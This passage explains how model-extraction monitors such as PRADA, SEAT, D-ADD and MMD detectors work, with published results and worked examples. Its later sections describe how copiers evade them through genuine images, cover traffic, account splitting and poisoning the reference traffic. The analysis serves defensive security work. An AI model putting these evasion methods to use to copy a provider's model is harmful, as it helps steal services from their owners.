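The simulated honest customers each sent 6,000 pictures. Some sent digits or traffic signs from the same collections as the original model's training data, some sent digits from the US postal service or Belgian traffic signs, and some sent random static. The false-alarm rate below is the share of 50-query chunks with at least one alarm. The attack columns give the number of queries before PRADA raised an alarm.

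| Original and δ | False alarms | Random, then lines | Jacobian | Random target class | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out car sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

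These counts mostly reflect how long each attacker waited before generating images. The attacks on the digit classifier began with 100 real images, and those on the sign classifier with 430. The attack with random images sent 5,000 before it changed its method. PRADA usually raised an alarm soon after the change.

For digits, even an alarm after 130 queries came rather late, because a clone trained on the 100 real images with well-chosen training settings already scored 82.9% on agreement with the original. The corresponding clone of the sign classifier scored 32.0% after 430 real images, so stopping that attack early would have prevented much more of the copying. The slow alarm for the attack with random images matters least, because that attack hardly works on deep networks. Its clone of the digit classifier scored only 6.3% after 102,400 queries.

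The attack that PRADA missed on traffic signs also produced the best clone for rehearsal. It changes pictures in steps about 2.5 times as large as usual. Juuti and colleagues explain that these steps happened to match the natural distances between photographs of signs, so the synthetic pictures didn't form a separate cluster.

Raising δ to 0.94 caught this attack after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms on ordinary traffic from cars that photograph a sign repeatedly as they approach it. Juuti and colleagues simulated this traffic with 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each sequence showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Pictures are close together within a sequence and far apart across sequences, so the distances form two clusters, as they do in an attack. The 0.1% in the table excludes this traffic.

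A maker of dashboard cameras would send this kind of traffic. None of the three thresholds in the table catches all four attacks on the sign classifier without also flagging such a customer. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. They suggest setting δ during a training period in which only honest customers use the service, but a provider may struggle to confirm that those customers are honest.

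The false-alarm rates are also per chunk, not per customer. Each simulated customer's 6,000 pictures make 120 chunks, so a rate of 0.6% means about 0.7 flagged chunks per customer on average.

PRADA also has to store pictures for every account. For an honest customer who sent 6,000 pictures, the growing sets took up 1.0 to 1.9 MB with digits and 28.1 to 30.2 MB with traffic signs, because PRADA added about half of the sign pictures to them. Juuti and colleagues consider this reasonable for a service with a few hundred customers at a time. With 100,000 such customers, the sign service would need about 3 TB. A large company could afford that, but these pictures averaged only 9.3 kB each, and larger ones would need more space.

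### Counting near-duplicates with SEAT

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Flipping or rotating a photograph changes most of its pixel values, but a person still recognizes it at once. 张 (2023) points out in *深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法*, a graduate seminar on detecting extraction attacks, that an attacker can use such changes to get past PRADA.

In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) proposed a monitor that instead uses an encoder to compare pictures. An encoder is a network that produces embeddings, like the one in a face service. The provider trains it on the original model's training images to give similar embeddings to pictures that look alike. It also learns to keep the embeddings of adversarial examples close to those of the pictures they came from. This suits the task because many extraction attacks use similar small alterations.

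SEAT stores the encoded version of each query and finds the nearest earlier one from the same account. If the two are closer than a set distance, they count as a pair. When the number of pairs reaches a limit, the provider closes the account. If the limit were 50 pairs, the camera maker could send 430 unrelated photographs without producing any pairs, but would lose the account after 50 near-copies.

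Zhang and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose. According to Zhang's summary, an attacker who altered existing pictures lost at least 29 accounts before finishing, whichever collection the pictures came from, and the error rate for ordinary users was below 0.05%. PRADA closed more accounts than SEAT in the standard attacks, but SEAT did better against attackers who adapted to the monitor. Counting closed accounts is useful because each closure sets the attacker back, though how much depends on how easily the attacker can open a new account.

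张 also raises several objections to the method. A customer may upload the same pictures twice by mistake, or photograph twins. The count never goes down, so an honest customer who stays long enough may reach the limit. The approaching car is again a problem, because if the encoder treats successive pictures of a sign as near-duplicates, one sequence of 30 pictures gives 29 pairs, and a second sequence would take the customer past a limit of 50. A provider could let old pairs expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

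### Later tests on natural and generated pictures

Attacks that use only natural photographs, such as Knockoff Nets, don't produce the mixture of natural and artificial spacing that PRADA checks for. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing and a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred different classes. W was only slightly lower than for honest queries, and the histograms were hard to tell apart. They got similar results when 10%, 20% or 30% of the queries were genuine CIFAR-10 images.

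PRADA reportedly also missed fully synthetic images, flagging none of those in ES Attack, the data-free attack that starts with random noise. Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the three countermeasures they investigated was effective against it. One version of the attack starts each image from fresh noise, picks a random set of class probabilities for it, and adjusts the image until the clone's answer matches those probabilities. The other trains a generator and penalises it for making images too similar to each other. Neither version makes images by taking a fixed step from an earlier query, so there is no reason to expect a spike. Juuti and colleagues also included random static in their honest traffic and counted any alarm on it as a mistake, which makes it less surprising that a monitor tuned this way misses an attack that begins with noise.

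*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the broadest comparison, testing PRADA and SEAT against six attacks on four image classifiers. Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief use natural images, which ActiveThief chooses by active learning. DFME and DaST generate all their images. The table shows the share of 500-query batches that each monitor flagged for two of the classifiers.

| Queries | PRADA, signs | SEAT, signs | PRADA, faces | SEAT, faces |
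| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 97% | 74% | 100% | 89% |
| Random target class | 97% | 77% | 100% | 79% |
| Knockoff Nets | 0% | 65% | 3% | 0% |
| ActiveThief | 1% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| DFME | 1% | 89% | 5% | 79% |
| DaST | 16% | 85% | 9% | 90% |
| Ordinary traffic | 9% | 4% | 6% | 0% |

PRADA did well against the two attacks that alter existing pictures, as expected from its assumption. When the attacker sent natural images, PRADA raised fewer alarms than it did for ordinary traffic, so an alarm would have been slight evidence that the customer was honest. The same happened with the CIFAR-10 classifier, where PRADA flagged 28% of Knockoff Nets batches and 36% of ordinary ones. That attack was serious, because its clone had the correct class among its top three answers for 97% of the test images.

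The results for DFME fit the worked example. When a generator makes all the pictures, they can be close together while the distances between them still form a single bell curve, which would pass PRADA's test. SEAT counts how many pictures are close, so it flagged most of these batches.

It is harder to explain why SEAT caught many of the natural images sent to the sign classifier but none of those sent to the face classifier. The sign images came from a different collection than the original classifier's training data, and an encoder trained on that data may place unfamiliar signs close together. The face encoder had probably learned to separate faces well enough that photographs of different people didn't form pairs. If this is right, SEAT would be least useful against an attacker with varied images of the same kind as the training data, which are also the best material for making a clone.

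Neither monitor could identify an attacker from a batch of 50 queries. PRADA flagged nothing, because it doesn't compute W until it has more than 100 distances. SEAT flagged 4.2% of the batches from Jacobian-based augmentation on traffic signs, compared with 4.4% of ordinary batches. A batch of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, while a batch of 500 contains 124,750, so an altered picture is much less likely to share a small batch with one that it resembles. Such short batches put both monitors at a disadvantage, because they are meant to build up a history of each account.

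Yao and colleagues were promoting a competing monitor, so their comparison is not neutral. They used the official PRADA code but made their own version of SEAT, adapting the original classifier as the encoder. It may have performed worse than the one Zhang and colleagues trained. Still, PRADA's failure on natural images agrees with separate experiments by Mei and colleagues and follows from how the method works.

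The face classifier in this comparison labelled photographs by gender, so the results are weak evidence about services that recognise individuals. PRADA would need changes to work with a service that compares two faces, because the service returns a similarity score instead of a class, and without classes there would be no obvious way to divide the pictures into growing sets. Repeated pictures would also be normal. A police force searching for one suspect might send the same photograph 5,000 times, and SEAT would count nearly all of them as duplicates unless the provider excluded exact repeats. For audio, Juuti and colleagues suggest measuring distances in decibels, but they tested PRADA only on images.

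## Comparing an account's queries with ordinary traffic

PRADA and SEAT compare an account's pictures with one another, so they can miss an attacker who sends varied natural photographs. Other monitors compare the pictures with the original model's training images or with past customers' queries. If the camera maker sends photographs of dogs and kitchens, the distances between them may look ordinary, but the photographs look nothing like the road signs in the provider's training set.

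These monitors rely on the assumption that honest customers' queries are, overall, closer in content to the training data than an attacker's queries are, and that the original model's internal representation of a picture captures the difference. Mei and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for their detector, D-ADD. Individual pictures often break the pattern. For example, an honest customer may send a photograph of a wet windscreen, and an attacker's collection may include a perfect stop sign.

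A monitor can apply the comparison to one query, to one account's recent queries, or to a window of traffic from many accounts. Scoring single queries requires no record of who sent what, so an attacker gains nothing by using several accounts. But if 2% of an honest customer's photographs look unfamiliar, a customer who sends 6,000 of them causes about 120 false alarms. A monitor that scores the account as a whole can allow for that 2% and still raise an alarm when 60% of the photographs look unfamiliar. A window that mixes accounts can reveal copying that an attacker has spread across many of them, but the provider can't tell from the alarm which accounts to investigate.

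### Scoring one picture at a time

The simplest score is the original model's own confidence. The provider flags any picture whose most likely class gets a low probability. Using a threshold that let 95% of ordinary pictures through, Mei and colleagues caught 65.5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 39.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures sent to a CIFAR-100 classifier. Confidence is a weak signal because recognizers are often confident about pictures unlike anything in their training data.

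*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses reconstruction error instead. The provider trains a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of a picture, on the original model's training images. The network reconstructs pictures like those well and others badly, so a large difference between a picture and its reconstruction is suspicious.

Reconstruction error alone hardly separated honest pictures from the slightly altered ones of Jacobian-based augmentation, which start as genuine images of the task. SAME therefore includes a second classifier, which the provider trains on reconstructed images to imitate the original's answers. If x is the query, x̂ its reconstruction, f the original and h the second classifier, the score is:

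S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖f(x) − h(x̂)‖²

The number α sets the relative weight of the two parts. When a picture has been altered, the first part stays small but the classifiers tend to disagree, probably because the reconstruction removes some of the alteration. Xie and colleagues report that SAME detected attacks better than earlier methods on digits and CIFAR-10. SAME needs neither the account's history nor examples of unfamiliar images for training.

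FDINet, the monitor that Yao and colleagues compared with PRADA and SEAT, labels each picture honest or suspicious and raises an alarm if the share of suspicious pictures in a batch exceeds a threshold. For each class, the provider selects anchors, which are training images that the original network classifies with high confidence. The traffic-sign test used 20 per class. When a picture arrives, FDINet measures its distance to the anchors of its predicted class at five layers of the original network. A small classifier uses these distances, 100 per picture in the traffic-sign test, to label the picture.

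With batches of only 50 queries, FDINet flagged 90.3% to 100% of the traffic-sign batches, depending on the attack, and had no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 80% of the 50-query batches from Knockoff Nets, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

The traffic-sign result is probably too favourable. Yao and colleagues took the suspicious pictures for training the small classifier from the same outside collection of signs that supplied the Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief queries. No picture appeared in both sets, but the detector had still learned what the attacker's collection looked like. The face test was fairer because it used two separate collections, and FDINet still did well, flagging 84% of 50-query Knockoff Nets batches and 93% of 500-query ones.

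HODA, a detector from 2021, measures how hard an account's queries are to classify. The provider saves copies of the original model at successive stages of training and checks how early the label for a picture stops changing. The earlier it settles, the easier the picture. HODA then compares the mix of easy and hard pictures from one account with the mix in ordinary traffic. For a traffic-sign classifier, unrelated photographs such as kitchens tend to be hard, because nothing in the training consistently ties them to one sign.

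### D-ADD's comparison, class by class

D-ADD compares features, the numbers that the original network computes just before it chooses a class. After training the original, the provider computes the features of all training images in each class. It then stores the mean of each feature and the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. D-ADD treats the features of each class as a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which the means and covariance matrix describe completely.

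For each account, D-ADD keeps a sliding window of the features and predicted classes of the latest N queries, with N set to 16 or 32 in most tests. The window starts filled with random training images so that a new customer's first odd photograph doesn't trigger an alarm.

D-ADD groups the window's queries by predicted class and calculates the mean and covariance of each group. It then measures how far each group is from the training images of the same class. Write μᵣ and Σᵣ for the mean and covariance of the training images and μₐ and Σₐ for those of the account's queries. The distance for class c is:

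d_c = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½]

This is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions. The first part grows when the account's pictures have a different average, and the second when their spread is different (tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class:

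score = Σ (number of queries in class c / N) × d_c

With a single feature, d_c is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the provider's training images of "stop" have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and its images of "yield" have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The two accounts below are invented, and each has a window of 16 queries.

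| Account | Class | Queries | Mean | Standard deviation | d_c | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Stop | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.75 |
| Honest | Yield | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.25 |
| Copying | Stop | 12 | 6 | 5 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 18.75 |
| Copying | Yield | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 3.25 |

The honest account scores 1 and the copying account scores 22. With any threshold between those scores, D-ADD would flag only the copying account and answer its current query with a random label.

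The comparison is class by class so that customers can send any mix of signs. A company that inspects only stop signs has no queries in the other 42 classes, so those classes don't affect its score. Mei and colleagues also tried comparing the whole window with the whole training set at once, but this worked badly when honest customers sent only a few classes.

When a window of 16 pictures is divided among ten classes, many classes contain only one or two. Such small groups contain almost no information about spread, so the score probably depends mostly on how far the pictures lie from their class centres. The small window does save memory, since 64 queries with 256 features each take up a total of 64 KB, whereas PRADA stores about 30 MB of pictures for an honest customer of the traffic-sign service.

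### Correcting for a different camera

A customer's pictures can differ from the training images for innocent reasons, such as a different resolution or background. This is called domain shift. D-ADD tries to compensate by moving each picture's features part of the way towards the class centres, in proportion to the probabilities that the original assigns:

new features = (1 − α) × old features + α × (average of the class centres, weighted by probability)

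Suppose a customer's camera pushes a stop sign's single feature up to 16, and the original model gives the picture a probability of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "yield". The weighted centre is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. With α at 0.5, the value in most of the experiments, the corrected feature is 12.7. This reduces the picture's distance from the centre of "stop" from 6 to 2.7. D-ADD uses the corrected features only for detection, so the customer's answer doesn't change.

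If the original model has low confidence about a picture, the correction moves the picture towards a point between several class centres, so it doesn't end up close to any of them. This is meant to leave an attacker's pictures looking suspicious. The correction should therefore help least when the model has high confidence in a wrong answer for an attacker's picture, or low confidence about an honest user's picture.

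The correction made a large difference on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the tests. With a window of 32 and a threshold that let through 95% of legitimate queries, D-ADD missed more than 30% of the attack queries without the correction and fewer than 5% with it.

### How well D-ADD detected attacks

The table gives detection rates from Mei and colleagues at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last four rows, the honest customers' images come from a different source than the training images. For example, the postal digits are smaller and noisier than the training digits.

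| Original's training data | Honest queries | Attack queries | Window | D-ADD | PRADA | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Same source | Clothing | 16 | 100% | 4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same source | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 99.97% | 4% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Same source | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 95% | 30% | 40% |
| Flowers | Same source | Indoor scenes | 32 | 100% | 82% | 49% |
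| Digits | Postal digits, all ten | Clothing | 16 | 98% | 0% | 43% |
| Digits | Postal digits, only three | Clothing | 16 | 94% | 75% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other photographs, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 94% | 51% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other photographs, three classes | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 97% | 80% | 42% |

Every attack in the table uses natural images from another collection, as Knockoff Nets does. For generated images, the evidence is indirect. Mei and colleagues ran two data-free attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier. The clones were 91% and 89% accurate without D-ADD and about 10% accurate with it, the same as guessing among ten classes. Since D-ADD gives random labels only to queries it flags as suspicious, it must have flagged nearly all of the generated images.

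A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high if each alarm spoiled an answer. The experiments with clones used a more lenient threshold, and the original model's accuracy on honest test images fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. That implies false alarms on roughly 0.5% of queries or fewer.

Larger windows separated honest accounts from attackers more clearly, because an average over many pictures varies less by chance. For the four simpler classifiers, 32 or 64 queries were enough even without the correction for domain shift. For CIFAR-100, the two sets of scores overlapped even at 512 queries. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how similar the attacker's pictures are to the genuine ones, which a provider can't know in advance.

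### Comparing whole distributions

D-ADD assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two batches of queries without assuming any particular distribution. It also doesn't need classes, so it can work on any input that a network can turn into an embedding.

MMD depends on a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. For a batch X with m queries and a batch Y with n queries, the squared MMD is:

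MMD²(X, Y) = average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs in X + average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over pairs in Y − 2 × average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over pairs across the batches

The first two averages exclude each query's comparison with itself. If both batches come from the same source, queries are on average as similar across batches as within them, and the terms roughly cancel. If the batches come from different sources, the last average is smaller and MMD² rises.

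For example, suppose each embedding is a single number and σ is 1. The reference batch from past customers is {0, 1}. One new account sends {0.5, 1.5} and another sends {3, 4}. In each batch the two numbers are 1 apart, so their similarity is exp(−0.5) = 0.607.

| New account | Within reference | Within account | Across | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0.5, 1.5} | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.743 | 0.607 + 0.607 − 1.486 = −0.27 |
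| {3, 4} | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.039 | 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079 = 1.13 |

The negative value is harmless. This form of MMD² averages zero when the sources are the same, so by chance it can fall slightly below zero in some batches and above it in others. It varies much less with larger batches.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, used MMD to monitor image services, including one for German traffic signs. Their monitor, VarDetect, turns each picture into 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. They trained the network to place the original model's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another. Attackers' pictures tended to fall nearer the noisy region, although the network had not been trained on any. VarDetect keeps an account's last 100 queries and raises an alarm if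 their MMD from the training images exceeds a threshold.

For traffic signs, Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect at several thresholds against three attackers, who sent random images, altered genuine images and unrelated natural photographs respectively. They also simulated an honest customer who sent kinds of traffic signs that were absent from the training data. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect flagged all three attackers but also the customer. At 1.0, it missed the attacker who sent natural photographs. Of the thresholds tested, only 0.5 flagged all three attackers without flagging the customer.

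In a later experiment, VarDetect blocked attackers automatically. This reduced the accuracy of the clone trained on unrelated photographs from 94.0% to 6.7%, and that of the clone trained on altered genuine images from 90.4% to 54.1%. The threshold in this experiment was 0.25, which would also have blocked the customer with the unfamiliar signs.

### The 2026 test on language queries

The most detailed published figures for an MMD monitor come from language services. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested one on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. The attack queries came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text based on Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included chat messages, film reviews and news.

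A small pre-trained network turns each query into an embedding. The monitor collects a window of 1,500 queries and compares it with 20 random batches of 1,500 past honest queries each. The window's score is the average of the 20 MMD² values. The monitor averages four kernels with different bandwidths (σ) to reduce the influence of any one bandwidth.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold without any examples of attacks. They drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the honest queries, calculated MMD² for each pair, and used the 95th percentile of the results. The measured false-alarm rate was 0.3%, below the 5% expected from that percentile, because each score used to set the threshold compares just two batches, while a new window's score averages 20 comparisons and therefore varies less. When the monitor compared each window with only one reference batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%.

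The next table gives detection rates for different shares of attack queries in the window. "Mahalanobis" is a simpler method that averages the queries' distances from the centre of honest traffic, adjusted for the spread of that traffic. The PRADA and SEAT results are for versions that Liu and colleagues adapted to text.

| Method | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
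| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

At 5%, a window has 75 attack queries among 1,425 honest ones, and the monitor caught an impressive 59.0% of these windows on average. Attackers are much harder to detect when their queries cover the same topics as those of honest customers. The monitor caught every such window when the attacker's questions followed the fixed template, but only 4% when the attacker sent Wikipedia text to a service whose honest customers asked questions about Wikipedia articles.

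Window size mattered most for these diluted attacks. In five of the combinations, when 5% of the queries came from the attacker, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with 100-query windows to 74.4% with 1,500-query windows. When at least half the queries came from the attacker, detection was close to 100% at every window size tested. A provider that monitors each account separately can therefore use much shorter windows than one that monitors mixed traffic, unless the attacker pads the account with harmless queries.

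The false-alarm rate of 0.3% corresponds to about six of 2,100 honest windows, some of which came from the same pools of queries. Liu and colleagues split each collection of honest queries at random, used 80% as the reference and drew the test windows from the rest. Honest traffic in the test was therefore as similar to the reference as possible. The result shows that chance alone seldom causes an alarm, but it doesn't account for the new customers and changing habits of a real service.

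### What happened to PRADA and SEAT on text

The comparison with PRADA and SEAT is harder to interpret. The adapted PRADA calculates nearest-neighbour distances between sentence embeddings instead of pixels. The adapted SEAT counts similar pairs in a window, but uses a general-purpose text encoder instead of one the provider would have trained for the task. Both methods were also designed for single accounts, but the comparison applied them to windows that mixed several customers' queries.

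Liu and colleagues also changed the alarm rule. SEAT normally raises an alarm when there are too many similar pairs, and the adapted version also raises one when there are unusually few. This two-sided rule caught all of the windows that contained only attack queries, compared with 64.3% under the normal rule, but false alarms rose from 7.0% to 13.0%. Some attackers' queries were evidently more varied than ordinary traffic.

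They also applied PRADA and SEAT to text with as few changes as possible. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, so it was no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users.

These results don't prove that MMD would beat PRADA or SEAT on images. PRADA works best against attackers who alter existing pictures by small fixed steps, and the language attacks have no equivalent of those steps. The test does confirm that PRADA detects particular ways of generating pictures rather than copying in general, so a speech recognition provider can't assume it would work on audio.

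### Honest customers who look unusual

Suppose a haulage company signs up for the traffic-sign service, and its lorries have infrared cameras, so stop signs in its pictures are grey. The company has no interest in copying the model, but its pictures differ from the training images and from every other customer's pictures.

The tests with postal digits are the closest evidence, and D-ADD's detection rates in them were 94% to 98%. But Mei and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test, at the value that let through 95% of that test's honest pictures, so the threshold for the postal digits was already fitted to postal digits. A provider has to choose its threshold before the haulage company arrives. The results show that some threshold would separate the company from an attacker, but not how often the company would trigger an alarm at the provider's existing threshold.

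The correction for domain shift helps if the original model still recognises the grey signs with confidence. If its probabilities are spread over several classes, the correction doesn't bring the pictures close to any of them. Customers who already get poor results from the service would then be more likely to look like attackers.

An MMD monitor can also flag a customer with ordinary cameras as unusual. A company that checks only speed limits sends a narrow selection of signs, and MMD compares that selection with all of the provider's traffic. The version of D-ADD that ignored classes made a similar comparison and did badly with such customers. Liu and colleagues wouldn't have noticed the problem, because they drew their honest windows at random from an entire collection. The problem is probably worse for face recognition, where an employer may send the same 300 people every day.

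Seasonal changes may cause a monitor to flag many honest customers at once. For example, a provider that collected its reference queries in summer will receive pictures of snow-covered signs in January. Liu and colleagues recommend checking for drift and recalibrating regularly with recent honest traffic. Pal and colleagues suggest that when the provider's security team finds that an alarm was false, it can add the customer's pictures to the monitor's training data.

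Updating the reference is also risky, because recent traffic may include an unnoticed attack. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the honest reference and setting the threshold again.

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms | Detection, 5% attack | Detection, 10% attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
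| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When a tenth of the reference consists of attack queries, the monitor never flags a window with the same proportion, but it nearly always flags clean traffic. A provider that updates its reference automatically could therefore cause its monitor to accept a slow attack. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a trusted core of old queries and controlling what enters the reference. To account for seasonal changes, the provider could also compare an account with other customers in the same region and week, since snow changes the pictures from all of them, while an attack changes only some.

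### Attackers with genuine pictures

The camera maker has years of street footage, so it can send ordinary photographs of traffic signs. These would resemble the training images at least as closely as most customers' pictures do, and all these monitors wrongly assume that queries used for cloning look different from ordinary ones.

Mei and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that an attacker with enough genuine data has no need to copy a model because it could train a comparable one another way. But the camera maker's footage lacks labels, which are what the service sells. Starting from a pre-trained model, Oliynyk and colleagues needed only 1,000 labels to make a fairly faithful copy.

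One of D-ADD's own experiments supports this. Mei and colleagues gave an attacker 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images to mix with pictures from CIFAR-100. The resulting clone was 89.4% accurate without D-ADD and 27.5% accurate with it. They count this as a success because a clone trained on the 5,000 genuine images alone was 70.5% accurate, so the attacker would have done better to leave out the CIFAR-100 pictures. But D-ADD has no reason to flag those genuine images.

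On CIFAR-10, FDINet caught most batches even though the attacker's collection partly overlapped with the original model's data. But its small classifier had trained on other pictures from the attacker's collection, so it may have recognised the collection rather than the attack. HODA measures differences in the share of hard pictures an account sends. An attacker who uses active learning to pick only borderline photographs might still send an unusual share of them, but some honest customers might also send that many.

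For the traffic-sign service, the haulage company with infrared cameras would probably get a higher score than the camera maker with genuine footage. A threshold low enough to catch the camera maker would then also flag the haulage company.

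## How copying escapes query monitors, and what can be proved about it

An attacker with genuine street footage can get past a query monitor because its queries are ordinary. Attackers with less suitable pictures can use cover traffic, mixing the queries they need with harmless ones, or split their queries among several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

### Why ordinary queries are safe

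A simple bound from statistics explains the problem with ordinary queries. Suppose a monitor examines one picture at a time and raises an alarm for some set of pictures. Its detection rate is the probability that an attacker's picture falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the same probability for an honest customer's picture. The difference between the two rates cannot exceed the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of pictures. For an account that sends N independently chosen pictures:

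detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ N × TV

If TV is 0.0001, the two rates can differ by at most ten percentage points after 1,000 pictures. If TV is zero, they are equal however many pictures the account sends. If the camera maker's footage is like that of other customers with dashboard cameras, a monitor that catches 30% of such attackers also flags 30% of those customers.

The bound covers only the content of the pictures, so the camera maker might still attract attention by sending far more of them than similar customers do. It might also send only borderline photographs, which would increase the total variation distance.

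### The cost of cover traffic

PRADA checks whether distances form a bell curve, so an attacker can try to send extra pictures that fill in the missing parts. Juuti and colleagues estimated how many this would take if the attacker knew the whole algorithm and the secret threshold δ.

| Original and attack | Useful queries | Cover queries | Cover queries per useful one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, Jacobian | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 |
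| Digits, random target class | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 |
| Digits, random, then lines | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 |
| Signs, Jacobian | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 |
| Signs, random target class | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 |
| Signs, random, then lines | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 |
| Signs, colour | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 |

Juuti and colleagues call these figures an estimated lower bound because they didn't make the cover pictures. They added suitable distances directly to PRADA's list and counted how many it took to raise W to δ. A real attacker has to find pictures that produce those distances, and the original model must assign each picture to the right class, since PRADA compares it only with earlier pictures of that class. But Juuti and colleagues don't prove that they chose the most efficient distances, so a better choice might need fewer.

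Their attempts to make real cover pictures failed. Neither random noise nor genuine pictures with added noise worked, because the cover pictures and the useful ones formed two separate peaks. Restricting the cover pictures to distances near the average didn't help either. Finally, they tried sending a picture only if it kept W above δ, but after about 50 pictures, they had to search thousands of candidates to find one more.

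These failures are reassuring only when the attacker has few natural pictures and must generate the rest. An attacker with many unrelated photographs may not need cover traffic, because PRADA often misses attacks that use them.

The extra queries may also be cheap. At the price Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon in 2016, the Jacobian attack on the sign classifier would have cost $0.67 without cover traffic and $4.78 with it.

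Liu and colleagues' MMD monitor compares a whole window of queries with past traffic. It caught more than half of the windows even when attack queries made up only 5% of them. An attacker who adds cover traffic from its own account to reach 5% has to send 19 harmless queries for each attack query, more than any attack in the PRADA table needed.

Padding also makes the attack last longer, which gives the monitor more chances to detect it. If 5% of queries are useful, a window of 1,500 contains only 75 useful ones, so an attack with 6,680 useful queries fills about 89 windows. In the hardest combination that Liu and colleagues tested, the monitor caught only 4% of such windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one alarm during the attack would be about 97%. At the monitor's average false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 89 windows of honest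 queries would be about 23%. An attack with only 1,000 useful queries fills about 13 windows, which reduces the chance of detection to 41%.

If the window pools queries from many accounts, the attacker doesn't need to send cover traffic, because other customers' queries provide it. If an attacker sends 1,000 queries a day to a service that receives a million, those queries make up 0.1% of its traffic. Liu and colleagues did not test shares below 5%.

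### Dividing the queries among accounts

PRADA and SEAT compare only queries from the same account. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that such monitors rely on the assumptions that the provider can link queries to one actor, for instance through an account or network address, and that different actors cooperate little. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA.

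SEAT counts pairs of similar pictures within each account. If an attacker assigns pictures at random to 20 accounts, the two members of a pair end up in the same account one time in 20, so SEAT misses about 95% of the pairs it would have found in a single account.

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, measured how splitting affects a defence for language models. The defence gave each session a suspicion score, which rose with the number of queries and also depended on their length and wording. Once the score crossed a threshold, the service added a mention of an obscure but genuine topic to its answers. The attacker in the experiment chose new questions from the names in earlier answers, so it used a large share of its queries on topics that were no use for training the clone.

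When the attacker sent 500 medical queries in one session, the defence lowered the clone's agreement with the original from 62.3% to 54.1%. The benefit shrank when the attacker split the same queries across more sessions.

| Sessions | Queries per session | Defence began at query | Reduction in agreement, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 15 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 16 | 3.9 |
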